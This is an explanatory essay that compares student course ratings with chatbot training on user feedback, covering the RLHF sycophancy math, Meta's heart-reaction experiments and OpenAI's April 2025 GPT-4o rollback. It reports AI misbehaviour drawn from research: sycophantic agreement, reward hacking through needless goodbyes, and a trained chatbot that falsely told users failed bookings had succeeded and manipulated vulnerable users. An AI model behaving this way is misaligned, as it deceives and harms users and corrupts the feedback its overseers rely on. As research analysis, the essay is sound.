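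An experiment can separate agreement from those other differences. Cheng, Lee and colleagues published one in *Science* in March 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then randomly assigned people to receive sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI advice about personal conflicts. In one part of the study, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives.

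Participants rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, had more trust in the AI that gave them, and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Some may have apologized anyway, and some may have had nothing to apologize for. But they rated these answers higher even as they became less open to the possibility that they were at fault, which is hard to count as a benefit.

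The parallel with lenient grading is fairly close if Johnson is right that students blame others for bad grades. A writer can blame the chatbot for calling an essay weak, just as a student can blame a teacher for a C. The parallel is looser if students are repaying a favor, because a chatbot's praise, unlike a grade, doesn't go on a transcript.

### Entertainment

In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published the best-known experiment on charm in teaching. They hired a distinguished-looking actor, gave him an impressive false biography and the name Dr. Fox, and had him lecture on game theory and the education of physicians. According to Armstrong (1980), the talk was full of double talk, false logic and irrelevant humor. Fifty-five psychiatrists, social workers, educators and others heard it on three occasions and found it clear and stimulating.

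This was a weak experiment. The researchers didn't compare the talk with the same talk in a dull voice or a sensible talk given with the same charm, so the good ratings could have come from the actor's credentials, his delivery or the audience's politeness. The audience answered yes-or-no questions, which people tend to answer yes. The researchers didn't test what the audience had learned, and its members were professionals, not students rating a course.

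Later researchers fixed most of these problems. As Marsh and Roche describe, one actor recorded six lectures, with three levels of content and either an expressive or a flat delivery. Each student watched one, rated the teaching and took a test on the material. In 1982, Abrami and colleagues combined the results of such studies and found that delivery had a large effect on overall ratings and a small effect on test scores. The reverse was true of content.

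In an experiment with 207 students, described in an abstract that Discover reprinted, students rated flat lectures higher when they covered more, but rated lively lectures about equally well however much they covered. Students who saw a lively lecture also did better on the test than those who saw a flat one, so lecturers deserved some of the credit they got for delivery.

Marsh and Ware reanalyzed the original data from these studies in 1982 and reached a conclusion more favorable to student ratings. When students had an incentive to do well on the test, as they would in a real course, delivery affected only their ratings of the teacher's enthusiasm, while content affected their ratings of the teacher's knowledge and organization. Without an incentive, delivery affected all five ratings in the analysis. So students can tell enthusiasm from substance when they have a reason to pay attention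 and the form has separate questions about each.

Peer and Babad showed university students the original 1970s film for *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014). Kurtz reports in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (2014) that they tried removing the expert introduction, rewording the questions and warning students about the tendency to agree. The students still rated Dr. Fox favorably. But when Peer and Babad asked whether they had learned anything, almost all said no.

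In a written answer, the equivalents of a lively delivery are a warm tone, length and polish. Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives some evidence on length and polish. They collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that agreed with each one. A reward model trained partly on human choices scored the sycophantic answer higher than a brief correction 95% of the time, but it usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the sycophantic answer.

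Both corrections were true, so truth can't explain the difference in their scores. The longer one may have scored better because of its length, its polish or its useful explanation. Human raters compared the sycophantic answers only with the longer corrections. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They could not look anything up, and they did not hold the misconception themselves. The experiment therefore tested whether a well-written falsehood could persuade a neutral reader.

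Tone is harder to isolate because it can change along with other qualities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. If users prefer a warm model to a cool one, they may be responding to the tone, the extra agreement or both. The Dr. Fox comparison fits polish well, because a fluent answer can hide thin content as a fluent lecture can. Whether it fits warmth is less certain, since warmth may be part of what someone wants from a conversation.

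### Felt ease

Peer and Babad's students could tell that a nonsensical lecture had taught them nothing. Students are worse at comparing two real lessons, as Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues found in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019).

Researchers randomly divided students in introductory physics at Harvard into two groups. In one class session, one group heard a polished lecture while the other worked on problems together before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups then swapped methods for a second session on a new topic. Both methods used the same content and handouts, and the lecturers were experienced and highly rated. After each class, the students took a test and reported how much they felt they had learned.

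Students scored about half a standard deviation higher after the active class but rated their own learning about half a standard deviation lower. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the effort of solving problems as a sign that they were learning poorly. A smooth explanation is easy to follow, and people naturally mistake following it for being able to solve the problem themselves. Students had only one session of each kind, so they might judge better with more practice.

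Marsh and Roche report that harder courses with heavier workloads get somewhat higher ratings. In *To get good student ratings should you only teach programming courses* (2021), Knutas, Hynninen and Hujala analyzed 1,295 evaluations from software courses in Finland and found that students gave lower ratings when the workload felt too light or too heavy. The bias that Deslauriers and colleagues found is consistent with these results, because it comes from how easy an explanation is to follow, and even a demanding course can have lectures that are easy to follow.

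In Microsoft's writing experiment, planning panels improved people's documents but made them rate the AI as less helpful. This is the closest AI parallel to the course evaluation findings, which apply most directly to people who use a chatbot to learn and may prefer a full solution to a hint.

### Identity

Some experiments keep the teaching the same and change only who appears to be doing it. For *Swimming against the Tide* (2017), Graves, Hoshino-Browne and Lui had two women and two men, all professional actors, perform the same eight-minute physics lecture. The actors rehearsed together so that their words and movements would match. The researchers randomly assigned 126 physics students at two American universities to watch one of the four recordings, without telling them there were others.

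Male students rated the male professors higher overall. Female students mostly rated the male and female professors equally, but gave the women higher marks for interpersonal skills. Both groups of students gave the women lower marks for scientific knowledge. Only two actors of each sex played the professors, so some of these differences could reflect one actor's performance.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Graves and colleagues describe an online course in which MacNell and colleagues (2015) switched the apparent genders of a male and a female teacher. Students gave higher ratings for promptness, fairness and enthusiasm to the teacher they believed was a man. But Basow and colleagues (2013) found no overall effect of gender when a computer-animated head gave an engineering lecture. Joye and Wilson (2015) paired one voice with photographs of younger and older men and women. The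 older woman got significantly lower ratings for effectiveness and rapport, yet her students had the highest quiz scores.

These experiments show that a teacher's identity can affect ratings of identical teaching, which is serious when the ratings help decide someone's pay. The size and direction of the effect vary with the subject, the students and the question asked.

A chatbot's name or persona could also affect its ratings, but this is the weakest of the parallels. A company usually compares two versions of a chatbot under the same name, so any effect of the name cancels out. The effect can remain when the company compares different characters or tells users that one version is new. In those cases, the company can give the same answers under each name or label and see whether the ratings change.

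### Testing one feature at a time

Graves and colleagues' design works for most features of an AI answer. A researcher chooses a feature, such as warmth, and writes two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test checks that both versions are equally correct and complete. The researcher then randomly assigns each person to rate one version and compares the average ratings.

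Everyone should give a rating, because otherwise the warmer version might only make people more willing to react. Both versions should answer the same questions, since the subject alone can shift ratings. In the Finnish courses, students rated classes on software processes about a third of a point lower than programming classes, after allowing for motivation and workload. Dozens of questions are best, so that one odd answer can't decide the result, as one odd performance could with four actors.

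Changing only one thing takes care. A gentler criticism is usually longer, for example, so the blunt version may need an extra neutral sentence to match its length. A difference in ratings also isn't a bias if the feature helps. If people are more likely to follow good medical advice when it is kindly worded, the kinder version deserves its higher rating.

The number of people needed depends on how small a difference matters. For thumbs-up ratings, a common rule of thumb for the number per version is

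*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average share of people who give a thumbs-up and *d* is the difference to detect. With this many people, the test has about an 80% chance of finding a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 70% to 76%, each version needs about 880 people, each rating one answer.

The controlled Dr. Fox studies suggest a useful addition, which is to vary correctness as well. Suppose the shares of people giving a thumbs-up are as follows:

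| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 70% | 76% |
| Wrong answer | 50% | 66% |

Warmth adds 6 points to a correct answer and 16 to a wrong one. Correctness therefore adds 20 points when the tone is plain but only 10 when it is warm, so warmth halves the ratings gap between right and wrong answers. A test that used only correct answers would not have shown this. Because half the answers in this test are wrong, the company should run it with recruited volunteers and correct the errors afterward.

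Testing whether raters reward agreement needs a different setup, because an answer that agrees with a mistaken user is also mistaken. The tester can keep the answer the same and vary the rater instead. For example, the tester can ask people whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then show everyone the same correct answer that it doesn't. If the people who thought it does rate the answer lower, they may be penalizing the chatbot for contradicting them. They may also just be harsher raters, so both groups should also rate a few answers on unrelated subjects. The same method works for praise if the tester shows one critique of an essay to the essay's writer and to other people who have read the essay.

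## How training on ratings enlarges a bias

A rating that slightly favors lenient teachers does little harm if nobody acts on it. At Texas Tech, leniency accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation in ratings between teachers. The harm grows when a university promotes teachers for high ratings or a company trains a chatbot to earn them, because both then get more of whatever raises ratings, including things that don't improve the outcome.

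### Grade inflation

Stroebe (2016), in *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching*, largely blames higher grades and less studying at American colleges on the use of student ratings to decide pay, promotion and tenure. If students rate lenient teachers higher, teachers who need good ratings have a reason to give better grades and set less work. By 2006, 43% of all letter grades were As, 28 percentage points more than in 1960. The time full-time students spent in class and studying fell from 40 hours a week in 1961 to 27 in 2003.

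Some teachers may do this deliberately, but Stroebe also describes how it could happen without anyone intending it. Students complain that a topic is hard, so the teacher spends more time on it and drops a few other topics from the syllabus. Grades and ratings go up, and the teacher keeps the change. After several years the course is easier, though the teacher was only trying to explain things better. Chatbot training resembles this second route, because it reinforces whatever raised the score without anyone having to intend the result.

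Many teachers believe that lenient grading raises their ratings. In a survey of 208 faculty members at California State University, Fullerton, about two-thirds thought that raising their grading standards would lower their ratings. At the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse, four years after ratings were introduced, 38% of respondents said they had made their courses less difficult because of them. But 40% said they now did more to spell out course objectives, which probably helped students. These are teachers' own accounts, and those who resented the ratings may have been more likely to reply.

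The national figures fit Stroebe's argument less well. The share of colleges collecting student ratings rose from 29% in 1973 to 86% in 1993, and grades rose from the 1980s onward. But grades had also risen steeply in the 1960s, before most colleges collected ratings, and leveled off in the 1970s as ratings spread. High-school grades have risen more than college grades since the mid-1980s (0.48 points compared with 0.35), although student ratings rarely decide a high-school teacher's career. And science departments grade about 0.4 points lower than humanities departments, though students rate science teachers too. Stroebe suggests that science teachers are more likely to see sorting students by ability as part of their job.

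Teachers may also raise grades to fill their classes. After Cornell began publishing median grades, the share of students in courses with a median of A rose from 23.5% to 33.4%. Some of that rise may have come from more courses becoming lenient. Ratings therefore look like one of several causes of grade inflation. There is a stronger case that they push individual teachers toward leniency than that they drove the national trend.

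Morrill models that push on individual teachers with a simple fraction:

departure from the right grading standard = pull toward leniency / restraint

In Morrill's model, the pull toward lenient grading comes from better ratings and from the benefit, or burden, of a larger class. The restraint is the teacher's conscientiousness minus the temptation to save effort by grading carelessly. In spring 2025, one teacher of introductory microeconomics at North Carolina State University gave As to 17% of students and another gave them to more than 80%. The model can explain this gap if the two teachers cared differently about ratings or class size. But Morrill assumes that leniency raises ratings, so explaining the gap this way doesn't confirm that it does.

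### What lenient grading did to later earnings

If ratings encourage leniency, we need to know whether leniency hurts students. In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) investigated this with records from high schools in Los Angeles and Maryland. They estimated how far each math and English teacher's grades exceeded what students' test scores, earlier grades and other characteristics would predict. They separately estimated how readily each teacher passed students who might otherwise have failed.

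The two kinds of leniency had different effects. The table shows what happened to students who spent one year with math and English teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient, holding the teachers' value added constant.

| | Higher average grades | More passing grades |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores a year later, Los Angeles | About 0.02 standard deviations lower | No effect |
| Graduating from high school within five years | 0.8 points lower in Los Angeles, 0.1 in Maryland | 0.5 points higher in Los Angeles, 0.2 in Maryland |
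| College enrollment, Maryland | Lower | Higher in two-year programs, lower in four-year programs |
| Earnings after high school, Maryland | $56 to $145 a year lower over six years | Slightly higher for the first three years |

Lenient grading that raises the average grade probably does harm because students who can get an A with less work do less work. Babcock's *Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation?* (2010), based on course evaluations at the University of California, San Diego, estimates that students would study about half as much when the class expected an A as when it expected a C, even with the same course and teacher. But raising an F to a D can keep a student in school, because a student who fails has to retake the class for credit and may never graduate. The benefits of a lenient pass were largest for students who already had low grades.

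Denning and colleagues calculate that a teacher whose average grades are one standard deviation more lenient lowers the combined lifetime earnings of each year's students by $213,872, or roughly $2,300 for each of about 92 students. The researchers observed earnings only in the first years after high school, when the loss was about 0.9%, and assumed the same percentage loss would last a whole career. The loss could shrink as employers learn what each worker can do, or grow if missing college matters more with age.

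The study covers high schools and doesn't test whether ratings made the teachers lenient. Its finding on average grades has some support from colleges. Denning and colleagues cite Insler and colleagues (2021), whose study used the US Naval Academy's random assignment of students to teachers. Students whose teachers gave higher grades tended to do worse in follow-on courses. But Morrill cites McKenzie and Allensworth (2025), who found that lenient grading slightly improved students' later outcomes, holding teacher effectiveness constant. A measure that mixed lenient averages with lenient passing could show either harm or benefit.

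The same distinction may apply to a chatbot's praise. Encouragement might keep a beginner from giving up, while calling a mediocre draft excellent removes the reason to improve it. A company that treated all warmth as a bias could remove useful encouragement along with the inflated praise.

### Choosing the top-rated of 16

To see how much leniency a university gets by selecting on ratings, imagine a department that hires the highest-rated of 16 applicants. If ratings follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, the highest of 16 will on average be about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in any other trait is

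gain = correlation with ratings × 1.77

With the correlations from Texas Tech, the department gains 0.10 × 1.77 = 0.18 standard deviations of value added to next-semester grades and 0.16 × 1.77 = 0.28 standard deviations of leniency. The department wanted a better teacher, but its choice increased leniency more than value added.

The 0.18 amounts to about 0.02 grade points per student the following semester. A department that could observe value added directly and hired the best of the 16 would gain about 0.23. The 0.02 already accounts for the extra leniency, because value added includes any effect of the teacher's grading on next-semester grades. The risk is to outcomes that those grades don't measure, such as earnings, which were unrelated to ratings at Texas Tech.

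These calculations assume that the 16 applicants are drawn at random from the same population and that each trait rises linearly with ratings. The second assumption may not hold for the highest ratings. Stroebe describes a study of 116 business courses in which students learned least from the lowest-rated teachers, but learned no more from the highest-rated teachers than from those in the middle. If that is typical, choosing the applicant with the highest rating gains less than 0.18.

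A larger pool of applicants increases both gains in proportion:

| Applicants | Rating of the top one | Gain in value added | Gain in leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Even with 1,000 applicants, the department hires someone only half a standard deviation more lenient than average. Because it is choosing among existing teachers, it can't hire anyone more lenient than the most lenient of them.

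But teachers who know that ratings matter can change what they do. At Wellesley, ratings fell when grades did. If the effect runs both ways, a teacher could raise ratings by grading more generously, which takes no extra time, whereas redesigning the course would take months and might not work. The correlations in the table describe how teachers happened to differ, so they can badly underestimate how lenient teachers will become when leniency is the easiest way to get a better rating.

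Training a chatbot also repeats the selection. A department hires the top applicant once, but a chatbot updated toward its highest-scoring answers writes a new batch, and the software selects from those again. If the spread of answers and the correlations stayed the same, ten rounds of choosing the best of 16 would raise the useful trait by 1.8 standard deviations and the bias by 2.8. The spread and correlations won't stay exactly the same, but the calculation shows how a weak bias can build up. To limit the drift, engineers usually penalize the chatbot for moving away from its starting point.

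### Training with a penalty on drift

With such a penalty, training looks for the chatbot that maximizes

average reward − *k* × distance from the starting model

where *k* is the strength of the penalty. A smaller *k* means more optimization pressure. If training finds the best possible solution, the new probability of each answer is

new probability = old probability × exp(*r*/*k*) / *Z*

Here *r* is the answer's reward, exp is the exponential function, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with a high reward become more common, and this effect is stronger when *k* is smaller.

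When *k* is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(*r*/*k*) is close to 1 + *r*/*k*. Substituting this into the formula gives the change in any trait, such as length, accuracy or agreement:

change in trait ≈ covariance of trait and reward / *k*

Covariance measures how much a trait and the score rise and fall together across the answers the starting model would write. If a trait tends to appear in high-scoring answers, training increases it, even if the designers didn't mean to reward it. Like Morrill's fraction for teachers, this fraction divides what encourages a behavior by what restrains it.

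Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this result to agreement with a user's false belief. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because an answer either agrees or doesn't, the covariance takes a simple form:

covariance = *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers)

where *p* is the share of answers that agree before training. Under light training, agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition.

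An example shows how small the gap can be. A user states a false belief, and before training the chatbot agrees with it 30% of the time. When raters see one answer of each kind, they pick the agreeing one 55% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices scores agreeing answers about 0.2 higher, since σ(0.2) is 0.55. If the two kinds of answer are otherwise equally varied in quality, the exact formula gives these results:

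| Penalty strength *k* | Share of answers that agree after training |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

The raters' preference is 55% to 45% in every row. That would look small in a survey, but with a weak enough penalty it determines almost every answer. Real training is more complicated, because engineers stop early and add other rewards, such as one for accuracy, that may favor the correction.

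The effect also depends on the starting model. If the model had agreed 1% of the time, training with *k* at 0.1 would have raised that to only 7%, because there would have been so few agreeing answers to reinforce. A company can therefore reduce the risk by making the chatbot reliable before training it on ratings.

Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with exceptional rewards can increase agreement even if correcting answers score higher on average, because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores. A company that checks only average rewards could miss this.

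### Where the gap comes from

Shapira and colleagues show that, if the reward model fits people's choices well, the direction of the reward gap depends on how raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. The strength of each preference matters as well as how often raters have it. If raters chose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because that answer was dangerous, the average reward gap would favor correction.

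Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the gap is larger when the person who asked the question rates the answer. A paid annotator may know that a claim is false, but the user who made it usually believes it. If the conjecture is right, training on users' thumbs-up ratings will encourage more sycophancy than training on annotators' choices, even if users and annotators like agreement equally.

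The researchers measured how common the gap is by adding a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they told a model to write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. These reward models therefore favored the truth on most questions, but training on them would still push the chatbot toward endorsing the user's mistake on a large minority.

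Next, they tested whether the gap predicted what selection would do. A chatbot wrote several answers to each question, and the reward model picked the best, much as the department picked from its applicants. A larger pool of answers led to more sycophantic choices on questions where agreement had scored higher, and to fewer on the others. This supports the mechanism, and the researchers weren't testing the same answers twice, because they had measured the gaps on a different model's answers. But the same reward model measured the gap and made the choice, so some agreement between the two was likely. The experiment also didn't use reward models built from thumbs-up ratings, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for those.

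### The proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

corrected reward = *r* − *λ* × (1 if the answer endorses a false belief, otherwise 0)

They derive the smallest *λ* that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example above it is 0.2, the size of the gap, and the chatbot would go on agreeing 30% of the time. When correcting answers already have the advantage, *λ* is zero and training proceeds as usual. The researchers prove that the resulting chatbot is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced among all those that avoid an increase, so it should keep most of the other improvements. Setting a separate *λ* for every question would be impractical, so they also describe a single value that prevents an increase on average.

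The correction prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove any the chatbot started with. It also needs software that can detect when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. If the software can't detect the user's errors, it will penalize the chatbot for agreeing with people who are right. The chatbot may also learn to endorse a belief in ways the software misses, such as leaving out the evidence against it.

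Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a chatbot with their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar agreement score when choosing among several answers and found that sycophancy fell. That result is encouraging for the penalty, but no one has tested whether the smallest effective penalty keeps the chatbot more useful than a cruder one does.

### When only a few users reward the behavior

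The covariance result applies to each prompt separately, so a bias can grow in some conversations even if it barely exists on average. Unlike a teacher, who gives one course to the whole class, a chatbot can treat each user differently if the conversation contains clues about what that user will reward.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that behaved acceptably at first. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated version. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, politics and advice about risky decisions.

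The chatbot learned to manipulate and deceive users. It encouraged some in harmful habits and told others that a booking had succeeded when the booking system had returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error, so they were pleased. A real customer would give the chatbot a thumbs-up and find out much later, on arrival, that the booking had failed.

In another experiment, only 2% of the users would reward harmful replies. The chatbot still learned to recognize these users from the conversation and manipulate them, while treating nearly everyone else properly.

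A test of average ratings would be very unlikely to reveal such a small group. If 2% of users were 30 percentage points more likely to give a harmful reply a thumbs-up and everyone else was indifferent, the average would rise by only 0.6 points. If 70% of users normally give a thumbs-up, a company would need about 93,000 people per version to detect that rise, by the rule of thumb for comparing two versions. If the other 98% disliked the reply, the average would fall, and the company might conclude that its raters discourage manipulation.

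The experiment established that a chatbot can learn harmful behavior even when few users reward it, so the company has to ask whether any recognizable group does. The experiment didn't measure how often real chatbots learn to manipulate people. Williams and colleagues deliberately chose situations in which they expected trouble, and the AI models standing in for users may reward things that few people would.

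Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the problem by using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot ended up manipulating users in subtler ways. They also mixed ordinary safety training into each round, which improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but only slightly reduced its harmful behavior toward the simulated users.

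## What happened when Meta and OpenAI trained on user reactions

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot on simulated users, but Meta and OpenAI have described what happened when they trained on the reactions of real users. Both companies' new chatbots did well on users' ratings, and the warning signs came from other sources.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta wanted a signal from users because paid annotators may not share users' priorities. To choose one, they checked how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down predicted retention (whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day). They controlled for how many prompts each person had sent on the first day and how often they had generated images.

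Hearts were the reaction most strongly linked to users staying. When the share of a user's first-day answers that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These differences are small. If 30% of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to just under 32%.

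This check compares users with one another, but the team needed to compare versions of the chatbot. People who already like the chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more, so hearts could predict retention even if the answers that earn them don't make anyone more likely to return. Education researchers average ratings by course section to avoid the same problem.

The team also tested whether single reactions could replace annotators' choices between two answers. They took a public collection of such choices, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labeled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. But annotators had judged every answer in that collection, whereas with hearts, 999 answers in 1,000 get a 0 because nobody reacted.

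### What the 0.95 correlation means

The reward model trained on a million of these examples predicted hearts well. The team tested it on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in the training data. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model would score the first higher about 85% of the time.

The team then used the reward model to predict how whole versions of the chatbot would do. They took ten earlier versions, none of which Meta had trained to earn hearts, and averaged the model's scores for each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The correlation between these averages and the change in the rate of hearts when Meta tried each version on live users was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful for screening new versions before release.

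The 0.95 compares predicted hearts with actual hearts, so it doesn't measure validity. Suppose the Air Force Academy had software that could perfectly predict a calculus teacher's course evaluations from recordings of the lectures. The predictions would have the same correlation with students' later results as the evaluations themselves, which was −0.31. If the Academy hired teachers based on those predictions, it would tend to favor those whose students later did worse.

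To learn whether hearts track benefit, Meta would also need a separately measured outcome for each of the ten versions.

The team could already see that hearts don't always measure benefit. Users rarely give a heart to an answer that refuses a request, so the reward model gave refusals low scores even when refusing was right. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team left the data mostly as it was and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the problem.

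### More hearts and more goodbyes

The team trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much hearts counted. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from live users, compared with baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
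| Unsafe answers to safety-test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 (a 9.7% increase) and 1,280 (a 28% increase). The 28% increase is well beyond chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a plausible range from under 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, when one enthusiastic user can send dozens.

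The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices. If its scores follow the usual formula for such choices, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. The loss was modest, but a company would not normally accept it if the only gain was more heart reactions.

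Han and colleagues read the answers and found that the most obvious change was in tone. The chatbot was more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Its answers were about as long as before, because the team had made sure that the reward model scored longer answers hardly any higher. Heart reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

The aggressive version of the chatbot also started saying goodbye too often. Users tend to give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the chatbot said goodbye each time. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in it.

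The goodbyes can't explain much of the increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" earns twice as many hearts as usual, adding "bye" to another 2% of messages would raise the total by only about 2%, but the aggressive version gained 28%. Most of the gain must have come from changes that are harder to count, such as the warmer tone. The goodbyes were easy to notice because they involved a specific word that was obviously out of place. If the chatbot had learned to take the user's side in every quarrel, someone reading the transcripts might have attributed it to friendliness. The team's list of metrics for the three versions doesn't include sycophancy.

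Counting also revealed the problem earlier than reading the answers did. The team reported visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But the use of "bye" had already nearly tripled in the moderate one, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example from the moderate version, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Before training, a company could check which words and habits are unusually common in answers that got hearts, then track how often each new version uses them.

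The helpfulness reward did not stop this because each reward model scored answers only to its own set of prompts. When the chatbot was training for hearts, no other reward penalized a needless goodbye. The team suggests rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but had not yet tried this.

They also warn that reward hacking may please users now and make them less engaged later. They chose hearts because hearts predicted retention, but they report live results only for hearts and leave training for retention and trust to future work.

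### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case was much more public. OpenAI later explained that it updates a ChatGPT model by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The new version looked good in most of OpenAI's tests. These included fixed sets of questions on math, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests that mainly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

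OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought this one felt slightly off. According to the company, they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though it is discouraged in the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company had to choose between acting on its testers' unease and going by users' approval, and it decided to launch the model.

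The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as quoted in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025).

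The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people used the product. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them. If users rate flattery highly, the training and the test will both reward it, so a good result can't reveal the problem. A university would make the same mistake if it trained teachers to raise their course evaluations and then used those evaluations to check whether their teaching had improved.

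### How much of this was due to thumbs ratings

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that thumbs ratings can favor agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse too, according to OpenAI, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. The company called all this an early assessment.

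A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless could add up. Suppose the main reward scores answers that correct the user 0.20 higher than answers that agree with them. Adding a thumbs reward that favors agreement by 0.15 leaves correction ahead by 0.05. A different change that reduces correction's lead in the main reward by 0.10 would, on its own, leave correction ahead by 0.10. If one update includes both changes, agreement is ahead by 0.05, so training makes the model more agreeable.

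The thumbs reward might instead have caused the sycophancy by itself, and OpenAI's separate tests of each change couldn't have shown this if they didn't measure sycophancy. To find out, the company could retrain the update several times, leaving out a different change each time, and score every version for sycophancy. Neither of its explanations describes such an experiment.

The thumbs ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI was in a position to know what it had changed, and it singled them out. Meta's chatbot also became more effusive when Meta added hearts to its rewards and changed nothing else. But GPT-4o was already somewhat sycophantic before April. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and the version they went back to had sycophancy problems too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user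 delusions*, a summary of a November 2025 *New York Times* investigation.

In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on which of two answers users preferred, in comparisons that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". The passages ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* add that early versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because the model was popular.

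A rater's generosity doesn't affect which of two answers they choose, but the person who asked the question is still judging the answers immediately. The thumbs reward was therefore probably one cause of the April failure, in addition to OpenAI already training the model to give pleasing answers. How much the thumbs reward contributed is unknown.

### Return rates as a target

The *Times* investigation suggests that OpenAI was tracking return visits as well as ratings. According to The Decoder's summary, the share of users who came back each day or week became a key measure of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In the April tests, a version known internally as HH won because its users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management released it anyway.

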